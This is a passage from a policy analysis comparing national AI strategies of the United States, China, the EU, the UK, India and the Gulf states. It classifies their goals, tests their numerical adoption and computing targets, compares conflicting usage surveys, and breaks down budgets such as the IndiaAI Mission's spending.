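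The plan has three phases. By 2027 AI should be part of all six fields, by 2030 it should drive economic development in general, and by 2035 China should have an "intelligent economy and smart society". None of the phases includes a milestone for models. In the English translation, China will "take the lead" in the 2027 integration, which sounds like a race with other countries. The Chinese word, *shuaixian*, can also mean "first", so the State Council may only mean that these six fields will go before the others.

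It then sets eight supporting tasks: better models, data, computing power, good conditions for applications, open-source communities, talent, law and policy, and safety. Better models are a mild capability goal, as explained earlier. Data, computing power, open-source communities and talent are enabling goals. Good conditions for applications are a deployment goal, and the last two tasks are governance goals.

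The State Council also lists China's advantages, which are abundant data, a complete industrial system and many settings in which to apply AI. All three help a country use AI. The White House says America leads in data centre construction, computing hardware and models. Both governments built their plans partly on what they think their country already does well, which complicates the earlier suggestion that governments write most about what they lack.

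With AI Plus, the State Council has moved its emphasis towards use. In its previous national plan for AI, the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, it wanted China to reach world-leading levels in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030 and to become the world's "primary AI innovation center". That is much closer to a capability goal, though it includes applications. The 2030 date is still ahead, so the older aim has not lapsed.

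The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, has a more competitive tone. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. He also points to military metaphors and talk of winning "the strategic initiative" amid "fierce international competition". Triolo finds that the whole plan puts more emphasis on security than the last one, which Chinese officials wrote before Washington imposed broad controls on chip exports.

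The AI passages include all four types of goal:

- Deployment: the legislature calls for progress on AI Plus in science, industry, culture, public services and governance.
- Enabling: there are plans for national computing clusters, cheaper computing power for small firms, national collections of training data, and better Chinese processors and software.
- Capability: the plan promotes models that handle images and sound as well as text, AI agents and AI in robots, and includes a modest line on exploring "general-purpose AI", a phrase that some read as AGI. It sets no level of ability for any of them.
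- Governance: it includes a framework for the reasonable use of training data.

The enabling goals are unusually prominent, and Ben Murphy of CSET offers a mostly domestic explanation. State universities and institutes produce a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and Chinese companies often fail to use them. Officials who think research is going unused will naturally write a lot about applying it. The plan also gives companies a bigger part in national research decisions and more freedom over how they spend state research money.

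Even so, a government can compete over applications. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee called on China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. This is a deployment goal, but like the American demand for the best systems, it is one that only one country can achieve. The 2026 government work report falls between the two kinds of goal. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, notes that it concentrates on AI Plus and on having Chinese models lead the world's open-source ecosystem, and leaves out AGI. Leading in open-source models is a capability goal if it means having the strongest models and a deployment goal if it means having the most widely used ones. Companies such as Alibaba want both.

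### The European Union

When the European Commission presented the AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025, the commissioner responsible for technology, Henna Virkkunen, described its purpose as making Europe "a leading AI Continent". The phrase leaves open what Europe would lead in. Chhangani and Kumar (2025), in *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?*, set out the plan's five parts, which are easier to classify:

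1. Computing power, through AI factories and pooled resources: enabling.
2. Better access to good data: enabling.
3. More use of AI in public services and industry: deployment.
4. Training and keeping skilled people: enabling.
5. A stronger single market for AI, with help in following the AI Act: governance.

None of the five headings is a capability goal. The ambition to build more capable models appears under the first, where the Commission plans the AI gigafactories. Chhangani and Kumar describe these as an attempt to catch up with the United States and China. They count about three large foundation models from the EU in 2025, against about 40 from the United States, so a promise to have the world's best models would not have been very credible. They also find few references to China in the plan. Its clearest comparison with a rival comes from Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness,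 which urged the EU to "exceed the US in education".

The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 focuses more on deployment. In it, the Commission covers sectors such as health care, car making, energy and farming, and asks organisations to consider AI first when they have a problem to solve. The Commission also announces a Frontier AI Initiative to bring Europe's leading companies and researchers together on the most advanced models. This is a capability goal, which is odd in a strategy for adoption.

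The previous EU text, the 2021 revision of the Coordinated Plan on AI, had four objectives: good conditions for developing and adopting AI, excellence "from the lab to the market", AI that serves people, and leadership in sectors where AI has a large impact. In the newer documents, the Commission puts computing power first. It still promises trustworthy AI, but much of the work under that heading now consists of making the existing law easier to follow.

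### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote as an adviser to ministers, sets three goals. The government should invest in the foundations of AI, push for its adoption across the economy, and make the country "an AI maker, not an AI taker". The first is an enabling goal that covers computing power, data, talent and regulation. The second is a deployment goal. It should start with pilots in public services, which ministers should expand quickly if they work.

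The third goal is the one ministers like to repeat, and it is the hardest to classify. Clifford wanted British companies to be national champions in important parts of the AI industry. He also proposed a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to maximise the country's stake in frontier AI. A stake could mean a British company with one of the best models, shares in a foreign company, or a data centre that a foreign company rents. The goal concerns the frontier, so it counts as a capability goal, though a weaker one than the American demand for the most powerful systems.

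The previous Conservative government's National AI Strategy of 2021 had the grander aim of making Britain a "global AI superpower". Its three parts were long-term investment, spreading the benefits to every sector and region, and governing AI effectively. Clifford kept versions of the first two, moved regulation into the section on foundations, and replaced the governance chapter with one on capability, focused on home-grown companies. That is a real change, since the British government had hosted the first global AI safety summit only 14 months earlier.

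### India

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 under the motto "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India". The first half concerns who builds the AI, so by the rule for home-grown models it is an enabling goal. The second half is a deployment goal. The mission has seven parts, in this order:

1. Computing power for start-ups and researchers: enabling.
2. An innovation centre to develop home-grown large models and models for particular sectors: enabling and deployment.
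3. A platform for datasets: enabling.
4. Applications for problems that ministries and state governments submit: deployment.
5. Skills: enabling.
6. Finance for start-ups: enabling.
7. Safe and trusted AI: governance.

The cabinet didn't ask for models that match the world's best, so none of the seven is a capability goal.

India's 2018 national strategy focused more on particular uses. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, wrote it under the slogan "AI for All" and chose five sectors: health care, agriculture, education, cities and transport. The cabinet's mission is organised around inputs instead, and ministries have to propose the uses. This is probably because officials found that researchers and start-ups could build little for any of the five sectors without computing power, not because India has moved away from deployment.

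### The Gulf states

In the UAE's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031, the government wants the country to be a world leader in AI by that year. Again it doesn't say in what, but its eight objectives help to interpret the phrase. Two are deployment goals: making priority sectors more competitive through AI and using AI in government services. One is strong governance. The other five are enabling goals: a reputation as a destination for AI, a good environment for AI companies, talent, research that works with industry, and data and infrastructure for a test bed. A coder could treat the research objective as a capability goal, though, because the government wants "world-leading" researchers. None of the objectives is about having the most capable models, which is unsurprising for 2019.

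The UAE's first AI strategy, from 2017, mostly listed sectors, including transport, health, space and renewable energy. The later strategy added talent, research and rules. More recent plans have returned to specific uses. The government of Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven emirates, wants to be the first fully "AI-native" government by 2027, with AI built into all its services. This is a deployment goal, though it also includes being first.

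Saudi Arabia's National Strategy for Data and AI, launched in 2020, was the country's first. The Saudi Data and AI Authority aimed to turn the kingdom into a global centre for data and AI. The strategy has six themes: ambition, skills, policy and regulation, investment, research and innovation, and an "ecosystem" in which firms and agencies take up AI. Skills, investment and research are enabling goals, regulation is a governance goal, and the ecosystem theme is mainly about deployment. "Ambition" covers the country's standing in the world, which the authority intended to judge largely by international rankings. A country may rank highly because of its publications, open data or investment, so aiming for a high ranking isn't good evidence of a capability goal. The authority also named education, government, health care, energy and transport as priorities.

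Humain, the state-backed company, has goals the strategy does not. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said he wants it to be the world's third-largest AI provider, behind those of the United States and China. This goal is about business size, and Humain could reach it by running other companies' models in Saudi data centres.

Qatar's national strategy, also from 2019, has six parts: education, data, employment, business, research and ethics. The researchers who drafted it wanted Qatar to produce world-class AI applications in areas of national interest and to use AI efficiently everywhere else. Both are deployment goals, and the strategy states them more plainly than Qatar's larger neighbours state theirs.

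### Do the American and Chinese plans converge?

Analysts often find American and Chinese AI plans alike, even though the two countries' officials sound like opponents. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*, an analysis of two documents from July 2025, finds that both governments want to speed up adoption at home, promote exports and open-source models to shape global standards, and manage risks without slowing development. Both had changed course: the Biden administration had treated scaling frontier models as strategically critical, while China had spent several years restraining its technology companies before it turned to AI for growth.

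The Chinese document in that comparison is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released at a conference in Shanghai. It is written for a foreign audience, and Just Security regards it more as a sign of where Chinese policy is going than as an instruction to officials. AI Plus, released the following month, is better evidence of what the State Council wants at home.

The wording of AI Plus strengthens the finding on adoption. Its main aim is to integrate AI across the whole economy, and the White House also sees the uses of AI as the source of growth. But the State Council treats better models as one of the supports for integration, whereas the White House puts the most powerful systems first and then adds applications with the words "but we must also".

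The United States and China both want foreigners to use their AI. The White House makes this the first objective of its third chapter, and Just Security expects the White House to favour countries that join its alliance and match its export controls. The State Council writes about cooperation and sharing, and offers AI to poorer countries without such conditions.

The word "converge" is misleading when applied to standards, because the United States and China are competing to lead in setting them. The White House wants the world to adopt American standards, and one of its objectives is to "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". China's new World AI Cooperation Organization is meant to make China a centre for work on standards and governance. Growing similarity on this point makes agreement between the two governments harder, so it is not common ground.

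All six sets of plans aim to strengthen adoption, so that goal doesn't help to tell them apart. Chhangani and Kumar find that the EU and the United States both want to strengthen adoption at home and that China has reached a similar conclusion. The British, Indian and Gulf plans contain the same goal. The plans differ in whether a government demands the most capable models and whether it names a rival. The White House did both in 2025, while the State Council did neither in the aims and phases of AI Plus.

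China's 2026 five-year plan narrows that gap somewhat. Chorzempa sees striking similarities between it and the US plan, since both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and are full of calls to accelerate. He thinks the largest remaining difference is the role of the state, with Washington removing obstacles and Beijing trying to build a supply chain that doesn't depend on the United States. The newest American body has spent its first weeks on risk and incident reporting. The two governments may have sounded most alike on adoption in their mid-2025 plans, though their language on competition has kept converging.

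### Main aims, second aims and gaps

| Case | Main aim | Second aim | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Global dominance, beginning with the most powerful systems (capability) | Leading the world in applying AI (deployment) | How much adoption would be enough |
| China | AI throughout the economy and society (deployment) | Self-reliance in computing power, chips and software (enabling) | How good Chinese models should be |
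| EU | A leading AI continent (unclear) | AI in industry and public services (deployment) | What Europe should lead in |
| United Kingdom | An AI maker, not a taker (capability, weakly) | Adoption across the economy (deployment) | What counts as a stake in frontier AI |
| India | AI made in India (enabling) | AI that works for India (deployment) | Which results citizens should see |
| UAE | A world leader in AI by 2031 (unclear) | AI in priority sectors and government services (deployment) | Frontier models |
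| Saudi Arabia | A global centre for data and AI (unclear) | Skills, investment and research (enabling) | Frontier models |

The American, British and EU plans mix capability and deployment goals. The White House combines them in a single sentence and Clifford in neighbouring chapters, while the Commission put its clearest frontier goal in its adoption strategy. China also mixes the two, but across several documents. AI Plus is almost entirely about deployment, the five-year plan adds models and international rivalry, and the 2017 promise of world leadership runs until 2030. India's mission contains no goal of matching the world's best models. The UAE and Saudi Arabia promise leadership in general terms and then list uses and inputs, so a coder who recorded a capability goal for them would be relying on one phrase.

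## Numerical targets and what they count

A government can promise leadership in AI for years without anyone being able to show that it has failed. It is easier to show that a government has missed a numerical target, provided that the target specifies what to count (the numerator), the group those things belong to (the denominator), a date, a data source and who is accountable for the result.

China's current five-year plan has a good example in its target for forest cover, which is meant to reach 25.8% of the country by 2030, up from 25.1% in 2024. The figure is forest area divided by land area, and the government surveys both. In EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, this is one of 20 headline indicators. Eight of them, including forest cover, are "binding", so officials have to deliver them. The other 12 are "anticipatory", which in Chinese planning means that the government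 expects to reach them but relies mostly on markets.

None of the 20 targets is about AI. The closest is for the share of GDP that comes from the core industries of the digital economy to rise from 10.5% to 12.5%, but strong growth in phone manufacturing would also raise that share. China's best-known numbers for AI are in AI Plus, and they do badly on the same test.

### China's 70% and 90%

The State Council promised in AI Plus that the penetration rate of new-generation smart devices and AI agents would exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. CSET's English translation uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, but the Chinese word, *pujilü*, is the same for both.

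The targets have dates, but it is unclear what counts toward them. Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council gives connected cars, AI phones, robots, smart home devices and wearables as examples of smart devices, so a person with a new fitness watch might count. The Chinese text also has the words *deng yingyong*, roughly "and other such applications", after the devices and agents. CSET's translation and the State Council's own English summary both omit these words. With them included, a chatbot on an old phone might also count.

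China's 2027 target for AI penetration has no stated denominator. The denominator could be people, households, firms or new devices sold, and the United States Studies Centre in Sydney found no guidance on how officials will measure penetration. Much of the press assumed the target referred to people. CADE's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption* reported that AI use should reach 70% of the population by 2027, or nearly one billion citizens. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, also wrote of "over 70% of people in China".

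Chinese state media interpreted the figure differently, and their interpretations varied. In *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, published in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, Lin (2025) took it to mean adoption of AI applications in the plan's six priority fields. Beijing Review's *China's AI blueprint* (2025) called it the penetration rate of "AI technology" and gave no denominator. Both came out within a month of the plan, so it seems unlikely that officials had given state journalists a definition.

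The population reading goes beyond the text, but it isn't a silly mistake. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which publishes the official internet statistics, uses the same word, *pujilü*, for the share of the population that uses generative AI. Its figures have risen quickly:

| Date | Users of generative AI | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% |
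| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% |
| June 2026 | Over 700 million | Over 50% |

The three rows come from TechNode (2025) and two Xinhua articles, *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) and *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). TechNode described the 36.5% as a share of internet users, but 515 million is about 46% of internet users. The latest count is an estimate, according to *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026).

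If officials adopted this measure for AI Plus, they would probably come close to the 2027 target. The rate has been rising by six or seven percentage points every half-year, and would reach about 70% at the end of 2027 after three more half-years at that pace. If they counted only internet users, they would already be at about 62%. But 76% of the users told CNNIC that they ask generative AI to answer questions, which is little evidence of how widely people use smart devices or agents. The same report found that 38.7% of internet users had bought smart hardware online in the previous six months. Officials can therefore choose from several measures at the deadline, and some will make the plan look much more successful than others.

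### Why Carnegie and MERICS doubt the figures

In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says he asked a number of people, including some Chinese people with a background in law or policy, whether the percentages covered the six fields or the whole economy. Their answers varied, and most said the text wasn't clear. Sheehan considers the targets "borderline impossible" to meet and impossible to measure, and concludes that they are gestures.

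These two criticisms don't fit together very well. Whether 70% is out of reach depends on what officials count, and by CNNIC's measure it is within reach. Sheehan's doubts apply much more strongly to the deep integration of AI into factories and offices, which is the plan's purpose.

His reasons are mainly economic. Local governments usually carry out this kind of plan by spending, and many are short of cash. Private investors lost money and trust when the government cracked down on technology companies, and investment in Chinese AI firms fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. AI is also harder to install than the payment and ordering apps that spread under an earlier campaign, Internet Plus. In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, Sheehan's colleague Scott Singer (2025) gives the example of a hospital, which needs months or years to fit a model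 to its medical procedures, regulations and existing systems.

Funding conditions have changed since Sheehan made the argument about money. Writing for DigiChina in March 2026, Triolo described a run of stock market listings by Chinese chip and AI companies, and banks that planned to increase lending to innovative firms by around 30%. But the listings he named were by companies that make chips and models, while Sheehan was worried about specialised start-ups that fit AI into other businesses. Sheehan also sees some reasons for optimism, because the plan gives local officials political cover to experiment and the richest cities, where most of the AI firms are, have money to do it. He still leans towards pessimism.

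*China's next five-year bet on AI*, by Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, treats the percentages as signals to party officials and firms about where to direct their efforts. Sheehan calls this process "call-and-response". Leaders name a priority, and officials who visibly act on it can expect better reviews and faster promotion. The target fails the test of answerability because no official will lose a job if the national figure reaches only 61%, but the target can still change what thousands of officials do.

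Arcesati finds more detail in the plans for provinces and sectors. One of these, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* from the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other agencies, sets targets of 1,000 high-level industrial agents and 500 typical applications by 2027. Both targets are countable, although the ministry would have to define "high-level".

She would rather track output per worker in each industry than the number of robots installed. China already has part of such a measure. Its five-year plan includes an anticipatory target for labour productivity to grow faster than GDP, but the target covers the economy as a whole rather than each industry.

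### Targets in the other five cases

The EU has the most carefully defined target. It aims for 75% of EU companies to use cloud computing, big data analysis or AI by 2030, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). National statistical offices survey firms every year with harmonised questions, and the Commission reports on progress.

The 75% target for businesses covers those that use cloud services or AI, so a company that runs its accounts on a cloud service and has never tried AI counts in full. The World Economic Forum's *Technological Innovation* (2024) mistakenly reports that AI uptake fell far short of a 75% target for businesses, but no such target exists for AI alone.

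In 2026, 46.7% of EU firms used cloud computing, 39.9% used data analytics and nearly 20% used AI, according to the European Commission (2026). Many firms use more than one of these technologies, so the percentages can't be added together. The share using at least one could be anywhere from 46.7% to 100%, so these figures don't show how close the EU is to its 75% target. The EU could reach that target even if AI use stayed at 20%.

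The Commission also reports that AI adoption rose by 48% in 2025. That is a rise from about 13.5% of firms to 20%, or six and a half percentage points. Adoption varies widely between countries. *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary of Eurostat data by the Italian telecoms company Gruppo TIM, puts adoption among firms with at least ten employees at 42% in Denmark and 16.4% in Italy.

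The EU's other main targets are for inputs. It wants to raise its share of the world semiconductor market from 9% to 20% by 2030. The Commission also wants to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

The best-known British target is also for computing power. Ministers accepted Clifford's recommendation to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers, at least twentyfold by 2030. In 2025 the government defined this as 420 "AI exaflops", 20 times the power of the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, but a machine scores higher if it works with shorter, less precise numbers, as AI chips do. This makes national figures hard to compare, and they also cover different things. China's official figure of 2,185 exaflops covers the whole country's AI computing, including private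 data centres, while the British goal covers only the research machines.

India's cabinet set a target of at least 10,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models). By late 2025, the IndiaAI Mission offered about 38,000. But that total combines fast chips with much slower ones, and it counts every chip researchers can rent, whether or not anyone is renting it.

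The Gulf states set more targets for economic results and use, though some are closer to forecasts. The UAE's AI strategy cites an estimate that AI could bring up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) in extra growth. As with outcome goals generally, nobody could separate AI's share of growth in 2031. Abu Dhabi's government promised in its digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 to automate 100% of its processes and introduce more than 200 AI applications. These are actual deployment targets, and the government can check them from its own records, though it also decides what counts as a process.

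Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority set out to have more than 20,000 specialists and 300 start-ups by 2030, and to put the country among the top 15 in AI.

The US AI Action Plan sets no numerical target for models, adoption or computing power. The administration came closest to setting one with the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme that the Energy Department launched in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. That is a target for outcomes, but there is no agreed way to measure research productivity.

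| Target | Numerator | Denominator | Data source | Who answers for it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | Smart devices, agents and similar applications | Not stated | Not stated | No one for the figure itself | Deployment |
| EU: 75% of firms by 2030 | Firms using cloud, big data or AI | Firms with at least ten employees | Annual survey | Commission and member states | Deployment, only partly of AI |
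| EU: 20% of chips by 2030 | EU semiconductor sales | World market | Market data | Commission and member states | Enabling |
| UK: twentyfold by 2030 | Public research computing power | Level in 2025 | Government records | Science department | Enabling |
| India: 10,000 GPUs | Chips on offer | None needed | Government records | IndiaAI Mission | Enabling |
| Abu Dhabi: 100% by 2027 | Automated government processes | All its processes | Government records | Emirate's government | Deployment |
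| Saudi Arabia: top 15 by 2030 | Country's place in AI | Other countries | International rankings | Data and AI authority | Unclear |
| US AI Action Plan | None | None | None | None | None |

### No benchmark scores

None of the main documents in the six cases sets a benchmark score or a place in a ranking of models as a target. Saudi Arabia's top 15 target refers to a ranking of countries. China's 2017 AI plan aims for a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and sales of security cameras can count toward that total.

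In 2025, South Korea's science ministry asked the teams competing to build national models to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading global ones. Even a numerical capability target like this is difficult to check, because the ministry has to choose which models and tests to use, and a new foreign model can turn a pass into a fail.

That may be why governments avoid such targets. They can buy computing power and pay for training courses, but private firms build the models, and a missed score would be public within hours. The United States also doesn't need a numerical target because it is ahead and can aim to stay ahead of other countries, though the White House doesn't say on which test.

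Governments mostly express capability goals in words, so a researcher who looked only at numerical targets would conclude that hardly any government cares about having the best models. A count of those targets has to be read alongside the stated aims.

### How many people and firms use AI?

Even a clear target needs a reliable survey to measure progress, and surveys of AI use contradict each other badly. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares three of them.

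| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Use of AI, by region | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

China is well ahead in the first survey, level in the second and well behind in the third, partly because the surveys measured different things. The SAS survey asked organisations whether they used generative AI at all. When it asked whether they had fully implemented it, American organisations were slightly ahead.

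The McKinsey totals appear to be shares of respondents, although CSIS treats them as shares of organisations in one passage. In Greater China, 25% of respondents used AI regularly for work and 31% for both work and personal purposes, which adds up to 56%. The North American figures, 15% and 42%, add up to 57%. Employees at companies that take part in a consultancy's survey are also unlikely to be typical of either country.

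Microsoft's figure for China, 15.4% of the working-age population, conflicts even more sharply with the official one. CSIS calculates that this is about 150 million people, while CNNIC counted 515 million users in mid-2025. Microsoft starts from usage data on its own products and adjusts for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. But over 90% of Chinese users rely mainly on Chinese models, according to TechNode, so Microsoft has to infer most usage there, and its estimate is probably too low. CNNIC is a state body reporting on a government priority, and its headline number doesn't separate daily users from people who tried a chatbot once.

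The UAE topped Microsoft's ranking, with 59.4% of working-age people using AI. The United States came 23rd despite having most of the best models, so a country's position at the frontier is a poor guide to how many of its people use AI. The UAE also ranks high in surveys of organisations. *UAE among 'most ambitious' AI markets, new report highlights* (Combs, 2026) reports that more than half of organisations in the country have introduced AI agents.

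Surveys of AI use within the United States also give different figures. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports the Census Bureau's latest figure, that a quarter of US businesses use AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. All three figures could be right, because the Census Bureau counts businesses and Gallup counts employees. Most American businesses are small, and a two-person plumbing firm counts as much as a national retailer in the Census figure, while many of the employees Gallup counts work for large employers.

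The wording of the question also greatly affects the result. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the reported share rose almost at once from roughly 10% to roughly 17%. If the White House had set a target of 50% adoption, it could now claim success using Gallup's first figure but would be far short of the target using the Census Bureau's.

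CSIS reports that China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, more than five times the 393,700 in the United States. This is firmer evidence of Chinese strength in automation than any of the surveys, because robots can be counted more reliably than people's habits. However, many factory robots repeat fixed movements without using AI.

### Reaching a target without the result

Even a good statistic becomes less reliable once policymakers use it as a target, because people change their behaviour to reach the number. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

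Kendra Schaefer writes in the DigiChina collection that local governments in China raced in recent years to build data centres so they could hit regional digitalisation targets and national performance indicators. They often ignored whether the local grid could power the facilities, whether renewable energy was available or whether anyone nearby needed the computing power. Officials could report a new data centre once it was built. As a result, China has scattered facilities that compete for the same limited supply of AI chips and use them less efficiently than large cloud companies would.

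AI Plus could produce the same pattern in software. A hospital that installs a chatbot nobody uses would raise most versions of the penetration rate. There are already signs of this. State-owned firms and local governments rushed to adopt models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, and Sheehan cites an assessment from a few months later that the results were "shallow, narrow, and slow". Experts quoted in Jamestown Foundation's *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* also consider current efforts superficial. Sheehan adds that a wasteful campaign can be worthwhile overall if the technology is useful enough, as he believes Internet Plus was.

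The EU wants 80% of adults to have basic digital skills by 2030, but it set that target before generative AI became common. MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, warns that member states could meet the target while their people still lack the skills they need by then.

China's planners have responded to the data centre race by taking back some control. The five-year plan calls for the "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure, which Schaefer reads as the central government deciding where capacity goes. The headline statistic still counts all installed computing power, including idle machines. CNNIC reported 2,185 exaflops for June 2026, up 177% in a year.

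## Public money: which programmes are funded

Budgets give some evidence of which goals governments are willing to pay for, including goals without a numerical target, because ministers can call everything a priority in a strategy but have a limited amount of money to divide. India has published the most useful figures, because its government breaks down the cost of its whole AI mission by activity. The other governments spread their AI money over many agencies, funds and state companies, which makes their totals much harder to compare.

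### How to classify a budget

A coder should begin by listing programmes, because a ministry's total doesn't show what the money is for. For each programme, the coder should then record the stage the money has reached, who is paying, and the type of goal.

The stage matters a great deal, because governments often announce the same money more than once. There are roughly four:

- **Requested:** a government has asked its legislature for the money.
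- **Approved:** a legislature or cabinet has allowed a ministry to spend it.
- **Awarded:** an agency has promised it to a particular recipient.
- **Spent:** the money has left the treasury.

Officials in Europe and China also often announce how much investment a programme will "mobilise". This figure includes private money they hope to attract, so it belongs in none of the four stages.

Private contributions need to be recorded separately from public funding. According to the House Science Committee, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) is putting $75 million into open-source AI models for science and the chip company Nvidia is adding $77 million. Only $75 million of the $152 million total is public money.

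The coder sorts programmes by the same types of goal used for stated objectives. If a programme has two types, the coder can assign half of its money to each, and should also report the results of assigning all of it to either one. Money that one public fund passes to another should count once.

### A worked example: the IndiaAI Mission

*Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a reply to parliament by India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, breaks down the mission's budget. The total is ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million) over five years, about $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of early 2024. Subtracting ₹102.69 crore for overheads leaves ₹10,269.23 crore to classify.

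| Part of the mission | ₹ crore | Share | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 4,563.36 | 44.4% | Enabling |
| Innovation centre (home-grown models) | 1,971.37 | 19.2% | Enabling and deployment |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.9% | Enabling |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.6% | Enabling |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.7% | Deployment |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% | Enabling |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% | Governance |

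The start-up money is enabling because the cabinet didn't tie it to a use. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* describes it as support for start-ups "from Idea to Commercialization", which could cover a model developer or a company that makes software for clinics. With the innovation centre's money divided equally, the totals are:

- Enabling: 4,563.36 + 1,942.50 + 882.94 + 199.55 + 985.69 = ₹8,574.04 crore, or 83.5%
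- Deployment: 689.05 + 985.69 = ₹1,674.74 crore, or 16.3%
- Governance: ₹20.46 crore, or 0.2%
- Capability: nothing

Deployment's share would fall to 6.7% if all of the innovation centre's money counted as enabling, and rise to 25.9% if all of it counted as deployment. In both cases, the mission spends most of its money on inputs, although its motto is to make AI "work for India".

The picture changes again when we look at who uses the inputs. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), a Bangalore think tank's budget analysis, reports that over 85% of the computing subsidy so far has gone to developers of home-grown generative models, such as Sarvam and BharatGen. If that pattern continued, these developers would receive about ₹3,879 crore of the computing money. Adding the innovation centre would bring the total for home-grown models to about ₹5,850 crore, or 57% of the mission.

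Takshashila describes India's large models as multilingual interfaces between citizens and public services, and notes that American and Chinese laboratories still have the strongest systems for reasoning. Ministers therefore seem willing to accept a mediocre model that does the job, which makes the goal deployment under the earlier rule for home-grown models. On that basis, the 57% could be added to the applications money, which would raise deployment to 64%. A coder who assumed that any government training large models wants the best ones could instead report that India spends the 57% on capability.

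The share for deployment could be anywhere from 7% to 64%, depending on how far the coder traces the spending on computing and what the models are for. On any reasonable reading, India's capability budget is not large, and these figures probably can't establish more than that.

All of this concerns approved money. India has spent much less:

| Year to March | First budget (₹ crore) | Revised budget (₹ crore) | Spent (₹ crore) |
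|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 552 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2026 | 2,000 | 800 | Not yet published |
| 2027 | 1,000 | Not yet published | Not yet published |

The IndiaAI Mission spent 3.5% of its original budget in its first year. Even if it spends the full amounts for the next two years, it will have used ₹1,819 crore by March 2027, or 17.5% of the total, after three of its five years. The 2025 budget figures come from Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*, and the rest from Takshashila.

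These figures also conflict with Takshashila's own statement that over ₹1,100 crore in subsidies has been "disbursed". The government had spent ₹19 crore in the first year and planned to spend ₹800 crore in the second, so it could hardly have paid out ₹1,100 crore for computing alone. The institute probably means that the subsidies were awarded, not spent.

By August 2026 the Indian government had chosen 20 home-grown model proposals and approved subsidised computing for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The news agency also counts 62 prototypes and 20 applications in use. The 237 projects are approved for about 9.3 million GPU-hours, which the mission's roughly 38,000 GPUs could deliver in about ten days. The total may leave out the large model developers, but it suggests that ordinary researchers are using only a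 small part of the capacity.

India's largest programme related to AI is outside the AI mission. In July 2026 the cabinet approved ₹1.27 lakh crore (₹127,000 crore) for the second phase of its semiconductor programme (Business Today, *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*, 2026), 12 times the AI mission's budget. The semiconductor programme is an enabling programme, but most chips don't go into AI systems, so adding its budget to the mission's would obscure the rest of the spending.

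### The United States: large requests, small awards

The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI-for-science programme, is the main civilian example. For the budget year that began in October 2026, the White House requested $1.2 billion for the office that runs it. This funding has an enabling goal because it would help develop several supercomputers at two national laboratories, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

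The White House proposed to take much of the $1.2 billion from the department's Office of Science, whose budget would have fallen by $1.11 billion. Biological and environmental research would have lost more than half of its money. Across all the department's science offices, the request was only $116 million more than the year before.

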